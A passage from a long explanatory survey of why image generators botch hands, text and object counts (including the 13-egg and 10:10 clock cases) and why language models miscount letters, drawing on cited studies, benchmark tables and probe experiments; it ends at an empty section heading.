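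It is less clear whether locality explains the errors of large generators, which also have attention layers that connect distant parts of the image. For a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the ideal score. Even this network therefore behaved partly like a patch mosaic, though attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the patches. However, r² measures agreement between pixels and could be high or low for reasons unrelated to limb counts.

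Oorloff, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2025) provide a more direct check in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation*. They trained a network with attention at three scales on 5,000 of the same clean photographs, and 22.1% of the hands it generated were wrong. Attention did not prevent the error, just as it did not prevent Stable Diffusion 3.5's errors with earrings.

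Oorloff and colleagues think that attention itself can amplify a stray blob in the early steps until it becomes a finger. They added a setting that makes attention narrower or broader and adjusted it during generation to lower an anomaly score. They also overwrote suspicious regions with new noise. Errors fell from 22.1% to 9.2%. This does not show that attention caused the errors, because the anomaly score is based on comparing each image with real training hands, which adds new information about what a hand looks like. When Sobieski and colleagues tried the method on a different network with fewer denoising steps, the error rate stayed at 29.3%.

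The two accounts also appear to differ on timing. Oorloff and colleagues intervene early, while the image is still mostly noise, whereas Kamb and Ganguli attribute the errors to the small patches used in the late steps. Image size may explain much of the difference. Five pixels is about a sixth of the width of a 32-pixel image, enough to cover much of a sleeve. In a larger picture, a finger is many pixels wide, so the network would have to determine its position earlier. The early and late steps may also both contribute to the same error, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

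### Compressed images

Most large generators are *latent* diffusion models. One network compresses the image into a much smaller grid, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, compressed each block of 8 × 8 pixels into one cell of four numbers. A finger in the background of a photograph can be less than 8 pixels wide, so compression could plausibly lose it.

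The models trained on clean hands allow a rough comparison, because some of them work directly on pixels.

| Study | What the diffusion model works on | Hands with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aithal and colleagues | pixels | about 31% |
| Oorloff and colleagues | pixels | 22.1% |
| Sobieski and colleagues | pixels | 29.3% |
| Fu and colleagues, 25 to 100 steps | compressed grid | 23–31% |

The last row combines miscounted fingers with hands too deformed to count. The ranges are nearly identical, so compression is clearly not necessary for the error, and it does not seem to add much to it for large, clear hands. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies used different networks and different standards for what counts as wrong, and the compressed model had already been trained on a large set of face photographs. We can also learn little from it about small hands, where compression should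 do the most harm. A better experiment would be to train the same diffusion model with and without compression. A simpler one would be to compress and decompress ordinary photographs and check whether the hands come out intact.

### What has reduced the error

One remedy makes the shape of the hand more prominent in training. Fu and colleagues had their model generate a plain silhouette of the hand together with the picture. With 25 to 100 steps, wrong finger counts fell from 13–16% to about 10–11%, and hands too deformed for a finger count fell from 7–18% to 2–5%. However, FID, a standard measure of image quality, got worse. Both models used the same photographs, so the original model had not learned everything they show about hands.

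Another approach is to repair the hand after the image is generated. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation*, fit a three-dimensional model of a hand to the malformed one and redraw that region to match. A hand detector's average confidence rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, and they did not count fingers.

Training on preferences has had larger effects on full-size generators. It uses pairs of images, one with better anatomy than the other. In the version called Diffusion-DPO, L is the tuned model's denoising error on an image and L₀ is the original model's error. Training increases the gap

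δ = [L₀(better) − L(better)] − [L₀(worse) − L(worse)]

by minimising −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−βδ))), where β is a constant. The model is thus rewarded for getting better at denoising the good image relative to the bad one, whereas ordinary training only ever uses good images.

*We Still See Broken Limbs* (Käs, Schönherr and Leibe, 2026) presents a dataset called BACON, for which ten people made 10,002 comparisons between generated images. They judged only the anatomy, including the number of limbs, the proportions and the joints, and had no preference in a third of the cases. Many of the prompts asked for unusual poses, such as a contortionist or a high jumper above the bar.

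Käs and colleagues used the comparisons to tune SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, and to train a program that scores anatomy. When the tuned model drew ten images for each prompt and the program picked the best, only 4.1% of the chosen images had severe errors. FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model about 4.6 times as large, had a higher rate. The comparison was uneven, since choosing the best of ten would presumably have helped FLUX.1-dev too. The 4.1% also counts only severe errors on a four-level scale, so some of the other images may have had hands with milder errors.

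*Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why preference training works. Two images generated separately from one prompt differ in many ways, such as lighting and composition, and the image with the better hand may look worse overall. The researchers therefore copied images with good anatomy and damaged one part in each copy, for example by adding a finger to a hand. They kept 10,652 pairs after people had checked them.

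HAF-Bench tests image generators with 500 prompts about individual body parts, hand gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole bodies. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded each image as pass or fail and was told to flag only severe and obvious faults. The results for FLUX.1-dev follow.

| Further training | Images with an anatomical error |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Good images only | 39.1% |
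| Pairs of separately generated images | 41.5% |
| Pairs that differ in one damaged part | 29.3% |
| The same pairs, with extra weight on the damaged part and a limit on the gap | 28.9% |

Training on ten thousand more examples of good anatomy barely helped, though that is few compared with what the model had already learned from. Training on pairs that isolated the fault helped a great deal without any change to the network's design, so the architecture cannot be the only reason the original model failed so often.

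The training objective seems a more likely cause. The ordinary penalty adds up squared errors over the whole image, so an extra finger that covers 1% of the picture accounts for roughly 1% of the total if errors are spread evenly. Li and colleagues gave the damaged region eleven times the normal weight, which would raise that share to 10%, but the weighting accounted for little of the improvement. Most of it came from showing the model matched examples of mistakes. The limit on the gap mainly protected the general quality of the images, which had dropped under ordinary preference training.

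### How often generators still fail

AI models are questionable judges of deformities in generated images. In a small pilot described in the supplement to *We Still See Broken Limbs*, GPT-5 often missed extra limbs and other severe deformities, and it approved some images that people had labelled completely deformed. Gemini 3 Pro did better on HAF-Bench, agreeing with human raters in 82% of decisions. Li and colleagues also had people judge the images, which helps correct for the AI judge's errors.

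| Model | Errors according to the AI judge | Errors according to people |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| SDXL after tuning | 76.4% | 85.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev after tuning | 28.9% | 26.8% |

The error rate the AI judge reported for SDXL was about ten percentage points too low, but its ranking of the models matched people's. These rates cover faces and limbs as well as hands, and they depend heavily on the prompts. The judge found errors in only 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's images for 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance, acrobatics and film. Sobieski and colleagues instead searched for a prompt that made SDXL draw bad hands. SDXL failed 77.1% of the time with that prompt, and their correction lowered this to 53.1%, although no single setting worked for every image.

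HAF-Bench and BACON tested open models from 2023 and 2024, so neither gives an error rate for the leading generators of late 2026. On identical prompts, the error rate that people found fell by more than half between SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, released about a year later. The portrait study that included OpenAI's 2025 generator did not score hands, but a generator that reliable with faces probably draws a relaxed, fully visible hand correctly almost every time.

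Difficult poses, such as interlocked fingers, hands gripping objects and twisted bodies, were still a common source of errors in the 2024 models, and two years of progress have probably not removed these errors completely. Even after tuning, the models of Li and colleagues also sometimes drew an anatomically plausible hand that made the wrong gesture when the prompt asked for a specific count, such as "counting to five".

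## Why do image generators miscount objects and misspell words?

Besides drawing hands badly, early text-to-image models were well known for misspelling words on signs and labels and drawing the wrong number of objects. Spelling has since improved more than counting. By late 2026 the best generators could fill a poster with nearly correct text, but several popular ones still could not reliably draw 13 eggs.

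### Encoders that hid the letters

A text-to-image model receives its prompt through a *text encoder*, a separate network that turns the words into vectors. In 2022 the encoders of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen all took tokens as input rather than individual letters. The image model could therefore spell a word on a sign only if the encoder had learned the spelling or the training data included captioned pictures of that word.

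Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested whether this caused the misspellings. They trained five image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps and changed only the encoder. Two used versions of T5, which works on tokens. Two used versions of ByT5, which works on bytes and so receives every English letter. The fifth combined a large T5 with a small ByT5. Each generator drew four signs for each of 500 words, and text-recognition software checked the spelling.

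The generators that received letters were more accurate than those that did not, by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 points on the rarest. The best scores were 94% and 83%, respectively. A shortage of text in the training pictures cannot explain the gap, because all five generators were trained on the same pictures, and about 71 of the 100 that the researchers sampled contained text.

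The generators also made different kinds of mistakes. Only the T5 generators wrote "Torondo" for "Toronto", or turned irregular verbs into regular ones, such as "fighted" for "fought", which they did in 11% of their attempts at 23 irregular verbs. They also got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four attempts, which suggests that the encoder lacked the spelling. The ByT5 generators never failed all four attempts at a common word, but like the T5 generators they occasionally dropped, repeated or merged letters, so some errors must arise in the image model itself.

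Access to letters remains the best explanation for ByT5's better spelling. ByT5 also learned over a hundred languages and saw roughly 70 times less English than T5, but that should have made its English spelling worse. However, human raters thought images made with T5 matched the prompt better than those made with ByT5 on 60% of general prompts. The combined encoder closed most of that gap and kept the better spelling.

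Seeing letters in the input helps a model spell, but it isn't necessary. When Liu and colleagues tested the encoders without any images, the largest T5 spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly and the largest ByT5 98%. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, works on tokens but spelled over 99% correctly after seeing 20 examples. It had learned the spellings from ordinary text, which the researchers call the "spelling miracle".

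### Text in current generators

Some later developers kept token-based models instead of switching to encoders like ByT5. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, for example, uses a 7-billion-parameter one that handles both text and images. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several other changes in published designs: encoding letter shapes, processing text and images together, building training up to paragraphs and page templates, and covering more characters. Published scores compare whole systems, so they do not show which change helped most.

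Scores for rendering text have risen. The CVTG-2K test measures the share of words a generator gets right in images with two to five pieces of English text. FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, gets 50%, Qwen-Image gets 83% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, gets 90%. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, notes that every system gets worse as the number of pieces grows.

Zhaoqianqian and colleagues set a harder test, with 1,600 posters, slides, menus and other designs that require an average of 634 characters each. These are some of the results for English prompts, on scales from 0 to 100.

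| Model | Well-formed letters | Complete text correct | Facts and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 50.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 71.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 84.2 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 95.5 | 66.1 | 97.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 97.7 | 70.8 | 99.0 |

The middle column makes the best models look worse than they are. GPT-Image-2 conveys 99% of the facts, which it could hardly do if three tenths of its text were wrong. The score for complete text also penalises extra or repeated words and relies on a program's transcription of very crowded images.

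Most of the remaining errors are clearly written, real words that are wrong in context, unlike the garbled signs of 2022. In one test, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept four key facts the same and increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters. On a menu by ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, the price of 12 yuan per skewer became 12 yuan per portion. The extra text lowered accuracy on the key facts by 12.6 points for Seedream and 22.9 points for Boogu, an open model. The accuracy of GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro hardly changed, and across the whole test they preserved 189 and 191 of 192 facts.

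*UltraText Bench* (2026) provides more evidence that the image model causes part of the problem. It compares three generators with "Turbo" versions that take fewer steps. The Turbo versions were 8 to 15 points less faithful to the requested text, although two of the three produced clearer lettering.

Progress has also been uneven across languages. On LongText-Bench, which tests longer passages, FLUX.1-dev scores 0.61 out of 1 in English and 0.005 in Chinese. Its main encoder, T5, learned from English text. According to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), OpenAI's first GPT-Image model scored 0.96 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. GPT-Image-2 scores above 0.96 in both.

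### The 13-egg test

In November 2026 a Chinese internet user complained that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao kept drawing the wrong number of eggs when asked for 13, and that it admitted the mistake but didn't fix it. Others reported the same problem with Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. A 上游新闻 reporter asked for 13 eggs and got 12 (*生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？*, 2026). *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (2026), in the newspaper 科技日报, reports that another user tried nine image models and only four succeeded the first time.

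*“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (李, 2026), a state radio report, describes image generators that were asked for 13 eggs and drew 12, 15 or 16, merged neighbouring eggs, or put eggs in the wrong rows. In the report, Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation estimates that mainstream models get 30–50% of images right on the first try when asked for more than ten similar objects. Wang attributes the figure to public industry tests but does not name them.

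Most published benchmarks are less favourable than Wang's estimate. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models four attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one image was right. Accuracy was about 60–80% for one to five objects and 10–30% for six to ten. For 11 to 15 objects, it was below 10% for every model except Google's Imagen 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Tencent's Hunyuan. Wang's estimate is presumably based on newer models, which could account for much of the difference.

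When only exact counts pass, a model that draws 24 objects instead of 25 fails just as badly as one that draws four. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, therefore also checked whether the requested number affects how many objects models draw at all. They kept the object and the starting noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt and had people count the results. The middle columns below show how often the larger request produced more objects, excluding ties. A model unaffected by the number would score about 50%.

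| Model | More objects when asked for more (2–8) | More objects when asked for more (12–25) | Exactly right (12–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

In the first two models, the number of objects drawn stops tracking the number requested soon after ten, while in the last two it tracks loosely up to 25. With only 16 kinds of object, the margins of error are wide, and FLUX.1-dev's 47% could be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The last two models use language models as text encoders, which may help, but they differ from the others in many other ways.

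Qwen-Image spells 83% of words correctly on one test, but on another it draws the right number of objects for only about a fifth of large counts. A likely reason is that a prompt for text includes the letters in order, while a prompt for thirteen eggs doesn't specify where each egg should go.

### No step that counts

Li Bohan, an AI researcher at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that diffusion models can recognise the meaning of "13" but have no mechanism for counting. They don't draw one object, add one to a total and check whether to continue.

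Experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium support this account. Yue and Vance found that the number word reaches the image model and affects its first steps. But when they changed "twelve" to "twenty-five", the layout stayed the same, while the count rose for some objects and fell for others. When they replaced only the detail in the starting noise finer than an eighth of the image, the layout held equally well and the count changed about two thirds as much as changing the number did. The number of objects in a crowded picture evidently depends in part on small chance events, such as whether a patch becomes one object or two, much as similar events can add a finger to a hand.

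They then took a grid with the requested number of objects, covered it with noise and let the model finish the picture. People counted the right number of objects in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. So the model can often preserve the number of objects already in a layout, but it lacks a way to turn a number word into a layout.

*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more training data would teach a model to do this, using artificial pictures in which every number from 1 to 50 was equally common. Training on 1,000 pictures cut FLUX.1-dev's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but with 500,000 pictures the error was still 4.5. No model the team trained drew the exact number more than 23% of the time, so unbalanced data cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the architecture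 is at fault, but they only fine-tuned existing models with a small set of extra weights for 10,000 steps, and a model trained from scratch on such pictures could do better. They raised accuracy from 20% to 85% by writing a suitable layout into the starting noise, a remedy similar to the grid.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, show mathematically why errors would grow so fast without coordination. Suppose an image has M distinguishable positions and each of n objects lands in one at random. Two objects in the same position merge into one. The chance that all of them stay separate is

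P = (1 − 1/M) · (1 − 2/M) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/M)

and the average number of objects lost is about n(n − 1)/2M. With 100 positions, the chance of a correct count is 90% for 5 objects, 44% for 13 and 4% for 25. If the generator deliberately picks an empty position some share λ of the time, the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. The model describes only mergers, so it cannot explain pictures with 15 or 16 eggs.

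In tests of nine systems, all scores fell steeply as the number of objects requested rose. The score is one minus the relative error, so generating 10 objects instead of 20 would earn about 0.5. FLUX.2 [dev] fell from 0.56 for 1–25 objects to 0.08 for 76–100. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 for 1–25 objects, and none exceeded 0.16 for 76–100. Above 50 objects, however, even the human counters often disagreed.

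### Egg cartons and rows

The other explanation for the eggs is that the model defaults to common numbers. Eggs usually come in boxes of 12, 16 or 30, so photographs tend to show those numbers. Wang adds that 13 is a prime number, so 13 eggs cannot fill a rectangle, and that models tend to produce tidy arrangements.

The two explanations imply different errors. If the missing counter were the only problem, 13 eggs would be about as hard as 12 eggs or 13 marbles, and the errors would scatter around 13. If cartons were the main problem, the errors would cluster at 12 and 16, and the same model would do better with marbles. The reported errors of 12, 15 and 16 are compatible with both. Generating a few hundred images of eggs and marbles, with requested counts from 11 to 17, would largely settle the question.

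Wang advises asking for eggs scattered on a table, which avoids the carton, or for rows of five, five and three. Li Bohan suggests rows of five, four and four. The evidence that these prompts help is anecdotal. The news reports give no success rates, and Li warns that the result still depends partly on luck.

Controlled tests offer some support for rows and none for scattering. Wadhwa and colleagues added instructions about arrangement to otherwise balanced prompts. Grids scored 0.45 on average, random arrangements 0.32 and natural scenes 0.31. They did not report a matching average for prompts with no layout instruction, and the detection software may count objects more accurately in a grid. Guo and colleagues found that splitting a large number into smaller groups within the prompt generally did not help. None of these tests used egg cartons, where scattering might have an advantage.

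### Clocks at ten past ten

Clocks provide clearer evidence of default answers in image generation. Advertisements have shown watches at 10:10 for decades, and generated clocks tend to show that time too. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), prompts asked for many different times, but 26% of FLUX.1's readable clocks and 48% of FLUX.2's showed 10:10.

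Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models, in three ways, for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
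| The same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

With digits, 25% of all dials showed 10:10, which was 44% of the wrong ones. So many errors with the same wrong time would be expected if the model had a default, and the miscounted crowds in the tests above show no such concentration. In six images from a pilot, the request had reached the model, because it printed the requested time on the dial, for instance in the date window, but the hands still showed 10:10.

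The drawing worked much better than words, just as the grid of objects did for counting. Some models also copied the drawing's look, so it may have helped partly by making the dials plainer. AI models read the clocks, and two independent readers agreed on 96% of the dials. No one has yet checked a random sample of those by eye.

Some image models no longer have this default. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5 image model drew every requested time correctly from text alone, while Flux.3 never got all three clocks right without the drawing. OpenAI has not said what it changed.

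Cazzaniga did not test whether the photographs cause the error, though it is hard to think of another source for such a specific time. But frequency in the data does not fully determine what a model draws. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared real pictures with ones that four older models generated from the same captions. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared more often in the generated pictures than in the real ones, and bird feeders and DVDs appeared less often.

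Image generators are also known for drawing a half-full wine glass when the prompt asks for a full one. The cause may be the same, since photographs rarely show wine filled to the brim, but the evidence is weaker than for clocks, where researchers can score an image objectively from the angles of the hands.

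## Why do language models miscount the letters in a word?

Unlike diffusion models, language models can count step by step, by writing out the letters and numbering them, but they often miscount when they answer at once. Part of the error arises because a language model receives tokens instead of letters, so the r's in "strawberry" do not appear separately in its input. This is the standard explanation, but several experiments suggest that models often have enough information for the right count and still give a wrong one.

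### Tokens hide letters but preserve the count

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". These tokens contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, so a model that knew the letters in each token could add them to get the correct count of 3.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that this works for any word and any letter, provided that joining the tokens gives back the word:

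(r's in the word) = Σ_i (r's in token i)

Every r in a word lies inside exactly one token, so adding up the r's in each token counts every r once. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the letter counts of all its tokens in a table. For 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have 5.2 million entries, most of them zero, which is small compared with the billions of weights in a typical model.

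This shows that a solution exists, but not that training finds it. A model must learn how each token is spelled, add up the letter's counts across tokens, and answer with the total. Large models such as PaLM learn spelling from ordinary text. Boman reports no experiments but proposes three tests. If the encoding matters, accuracy should change when the same word is split into different tokens. If counting itself is hard, accuracy should fall as the letter appears more times in the word. If the model can use a written spelling, including the correct one in the prompt should improve accuracy.

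### Which words cause errors

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63–74%. Rare words were no harder than common ones. Errors correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72) and much less with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise letters but not count them.

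A model that cannot count at all could still get some words right on their test. If it listed a word's letters and wrote "1" next to each, it would get every word without repeated letters right and every other word wrong, which is close to the pattern they found. Repetition may also explain why common letters cause more errors than rare ones, since common letters are more likely to occur twice in a word, but it may not be the only reason. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports 6–12% better performance on rare letters and suggests that the vectors for rare letters carry less distracting information.

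In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested counting a letter separately from finding it. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection and asked seven models how often a letter occurs, how many different characters the string has, and where a letter first and last occurs. The models had to reply with only a number. The table leaves out the question about different characters. A negative correlation means that GPT-4o was less accurate when the property was larger.

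| | Count a letter | Find its first position | Find its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of seven models | 77% | 44% | 32% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 89% | 65% | 63% |
| Correlation with word length | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Correlation with the correct answer | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Correlation with number of tokens | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with length of the token holding the letter | – | −0.25 | −0.26 |

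GPT-4o's counting errors depended mainly on how many times the letter occurred, while its position errors depended most on the length of the token that contained the letter. This difference makes sense because counting r's requires only the total for each token, but locating one requires the order of the letters inside the token, and long tokens hide more of that order. Tokenization therefore explains position errors better than counting errors.

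All of these correlations are weak, though. Even −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right. The number of tokens is also an ambiguous measure, because cutting a ten-letter word into five tokens instead of two exposes more of its letters but leaves more numbers to add. These effects could cancel out, so a correlation near zero does not show that the encoding is harmless.

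*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for the encoding, although it tested models on the length of a word, not the occurrences of one letter. Without reasoning, the eight open models tested, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, were right about 43 of 44 English words that formed a single token, but only 46% of those with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain the drop by itself.

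The comparison between English words and random strings of the same lengths is more informative. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If familiarity were what mattered, the English words should have been easier. The models' mistakes on English words also tended to involve long tokens. For example, Google's Gemma 4 received "verisimilarly" as "ver", "isim" and "ilarly" and counted 14 letters instead of 13.

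### The right count inside the network

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the correct count inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

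The models' wrong answers differed by model family. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. "1" is a natural default because a letter that appears in a word usually appears once. After further training as chat assistants, most of the models alternated between "1" and "2", and accuracy rose only to around 40%.

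The famous answer that "strawberry" has two r's is consistent with such a default, but a model would also answer two if it counted only the r's in "berry". One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of its cause, and researchers need to test many words with different correct counts to tell a default from a failed addition.

To find out whether the models had the right count at all, Datta and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to predict a fact about the input from a network's internal activity. If h is the vector at one position in one layer, the probe computes

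z = W · h

and chooses the count with the highest value in z. The researchers trained separate probes for each letter and tested them on words that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not simply memorise the answers.

In one Qwen model, probes recovered the letter counts of single tokens with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the word's last token, they recovered the whole word's count with over 80% accuracy, so the model had evidently done most of the addition by that point. Accuracy was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Probes could often recover the correct count even when the model answered incorrectly.

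Datta and colleagues then converted the activity in each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there. When a model answered wrongly, its last layers made the default more likely and the correct count less likely. The final layer alone raised the probability of the default by about 30 percentage points in the Qwen model and 7 in a Llama model. The researchers call this suppression of the correct answer.

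That description may be too strong. The selected cases all had wrong answers, so the wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some point, and the model may just settle on its answer late. A probe can also read a number that the network does not use. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested this in six larger models that were counting identical items. Changing the readable count at the end of the prompt almost never changed the answer, but changing it at the positions of the items, about halfway through the network, changed the answer in three of the models.

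### Giving the model single letters

A more direct test is to change the encoding while keeping the model the same. Byte-pair vocabularies include single letters, so an experimenter can feed "berry" to a model as b, e, r, r and y instead of as one token.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B counts letters better when it receives a string as single characters instead of its normal tokens. They chose 1,001 strings of 5 to 10 characters that each normally form a single token, and asked the model how often the most common letter occurs in each. Accuracy was 66.5% with normal tokens and 73.5% with single characters. The model had received no extra training or information about the words, so the change in encoding caused the improvement.

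In the test with normal tokens, each string was a single token, so the model had no counts to add across tokens. It still got a third of the answers wrong, so difficulty with that addition cannot be the whole explanation.

Feeding the model single letters removed about a fifth of the errors. This probably understates the effect of the encoding, because the model had never learned to read text in this form and the unfamiliar input may have caused errors of its own. Across 20 benchmarks, it kept an average of 79% of its normal performance when given single characters. Its score fell from 68.0 to 52.7 even on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-editing tasks. Testing a model trained on single letters from the start would be fairer.

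### Counting whole words in a list

Researchers can use lists to test whether models also miscount things that tokens do not hide. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Spaces separated the items, so a model could count them without knowing how they were spelled. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings of letters and digits, which took up about four times as many tokens in the longest lists.

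| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number for an odd one |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number for an odd one |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | a number that is too low |

All seven models in the main comparison did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, so more tokens do not always make counting harder. But the random strings were also easier to tell apart than common nouns, which could have outweighed some harm from the extra tokens.

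The encoding is unlikely to explain the pattern of mistakes. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. One extra word is unlikely to make a list that much harder to read. When answers were wrong, probes again found the correct count with 85–96% accuracy, compared with about 7% when the researchers shuffled the counts used to train the probes.

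Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether they could stop a late layer from making a correct answer wrong by reversing and halving the output of the small network in that layer. This corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma, which made the same kind of mistake. In one test on Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The late layers therefore affect the answer, but they do more than suppress correct answers. The same mistake may also need different fixes in different models.

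### Spelling and reasoning before the answer

Uzan and Pinter mention, as a partial remedy, asking the model to spell the word first. If a model writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", the letters become separate tokens in its text, which it can use when it answers. This removes the difficulty of recovering the letters, but the model still has to count them.

Numbering the items also makes the counting explicit. When Ait Hou and colleagues told three models to number the items in a list before answering, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, even for OLMo, which had done very poorly when answering directly. After numbering the last item, a model only has to repeat that number. The same method should work for the r's in a word, though they did not test letters.

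Reasoning models can write such steps without being told to, but the benefit varies. In tests by Larni and colleagues, models gave the correct length of English words with six or more tokens 46% of the time without reasoning and 75% of the time with it. Some of that difference may come from the choice of models, because several were tested in only one mode. Gemma 4 31B was tested in both, and reasoning made almost no difference to its results on the four easiest tasks. When given four examples, Qwen3.6 27B recognised palindromes less accurately with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

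Reasoning is even less useful for counting long rows of identical items. Dai and Fan gave 77 models sequences such as "a, a, a", with reasoning on and off, and measured the longest sequence each model could usually count exactly. Reasoning left the median length unchanged, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens. In a row of identical a's, a note that the count has reached 40 does not show which a was the fortieth. A model can keep its place much more easily in a short word, because there are few letters and neighbouring ones mostly differ.

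Training for reasoning is not enough to remove a default either. A Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still favoured even numbers in the list test. It scored 45% on common words, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 70%.

### How much of the error comes from the encoding?

The probe results allow a rough estimate of what causes the errors in small models that answer at once. These models were right around 35% of the time, while probes could read the count at the end of the word at least 80% of the time. If the answers had been as accurate as the probes, about two thirds of the errors would have disappeared. By this estimate, most errors occurred because the network failed to use a count it had already worked out, and at most a third came from missing spellings or faulty addition.

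The single-letter experiment suggests something similar, since changing the encoding removed only a fifth of the errors. Neither figure is precise, because the probes were trained for exactly this task and tested on a somewhat different mix of words and counts, and the single letters were unfamiliar input. The two estimates also come from different models and different questions.

The two causes are also partly connected. Dai and Fan found that the median model could count about 50 identical items, far more than the number of times any letter occurs in an ordinary word. Such a model should be able to count three r's once they are separate tokens. Grouping letters into tokens may therefore cause the error indirectly, by leaving the model with an internal count too weak to override a default answer. If so, changing the encoding, strengthening the internal count or having the model number the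 letters could each reduce the error.

### How well current models count

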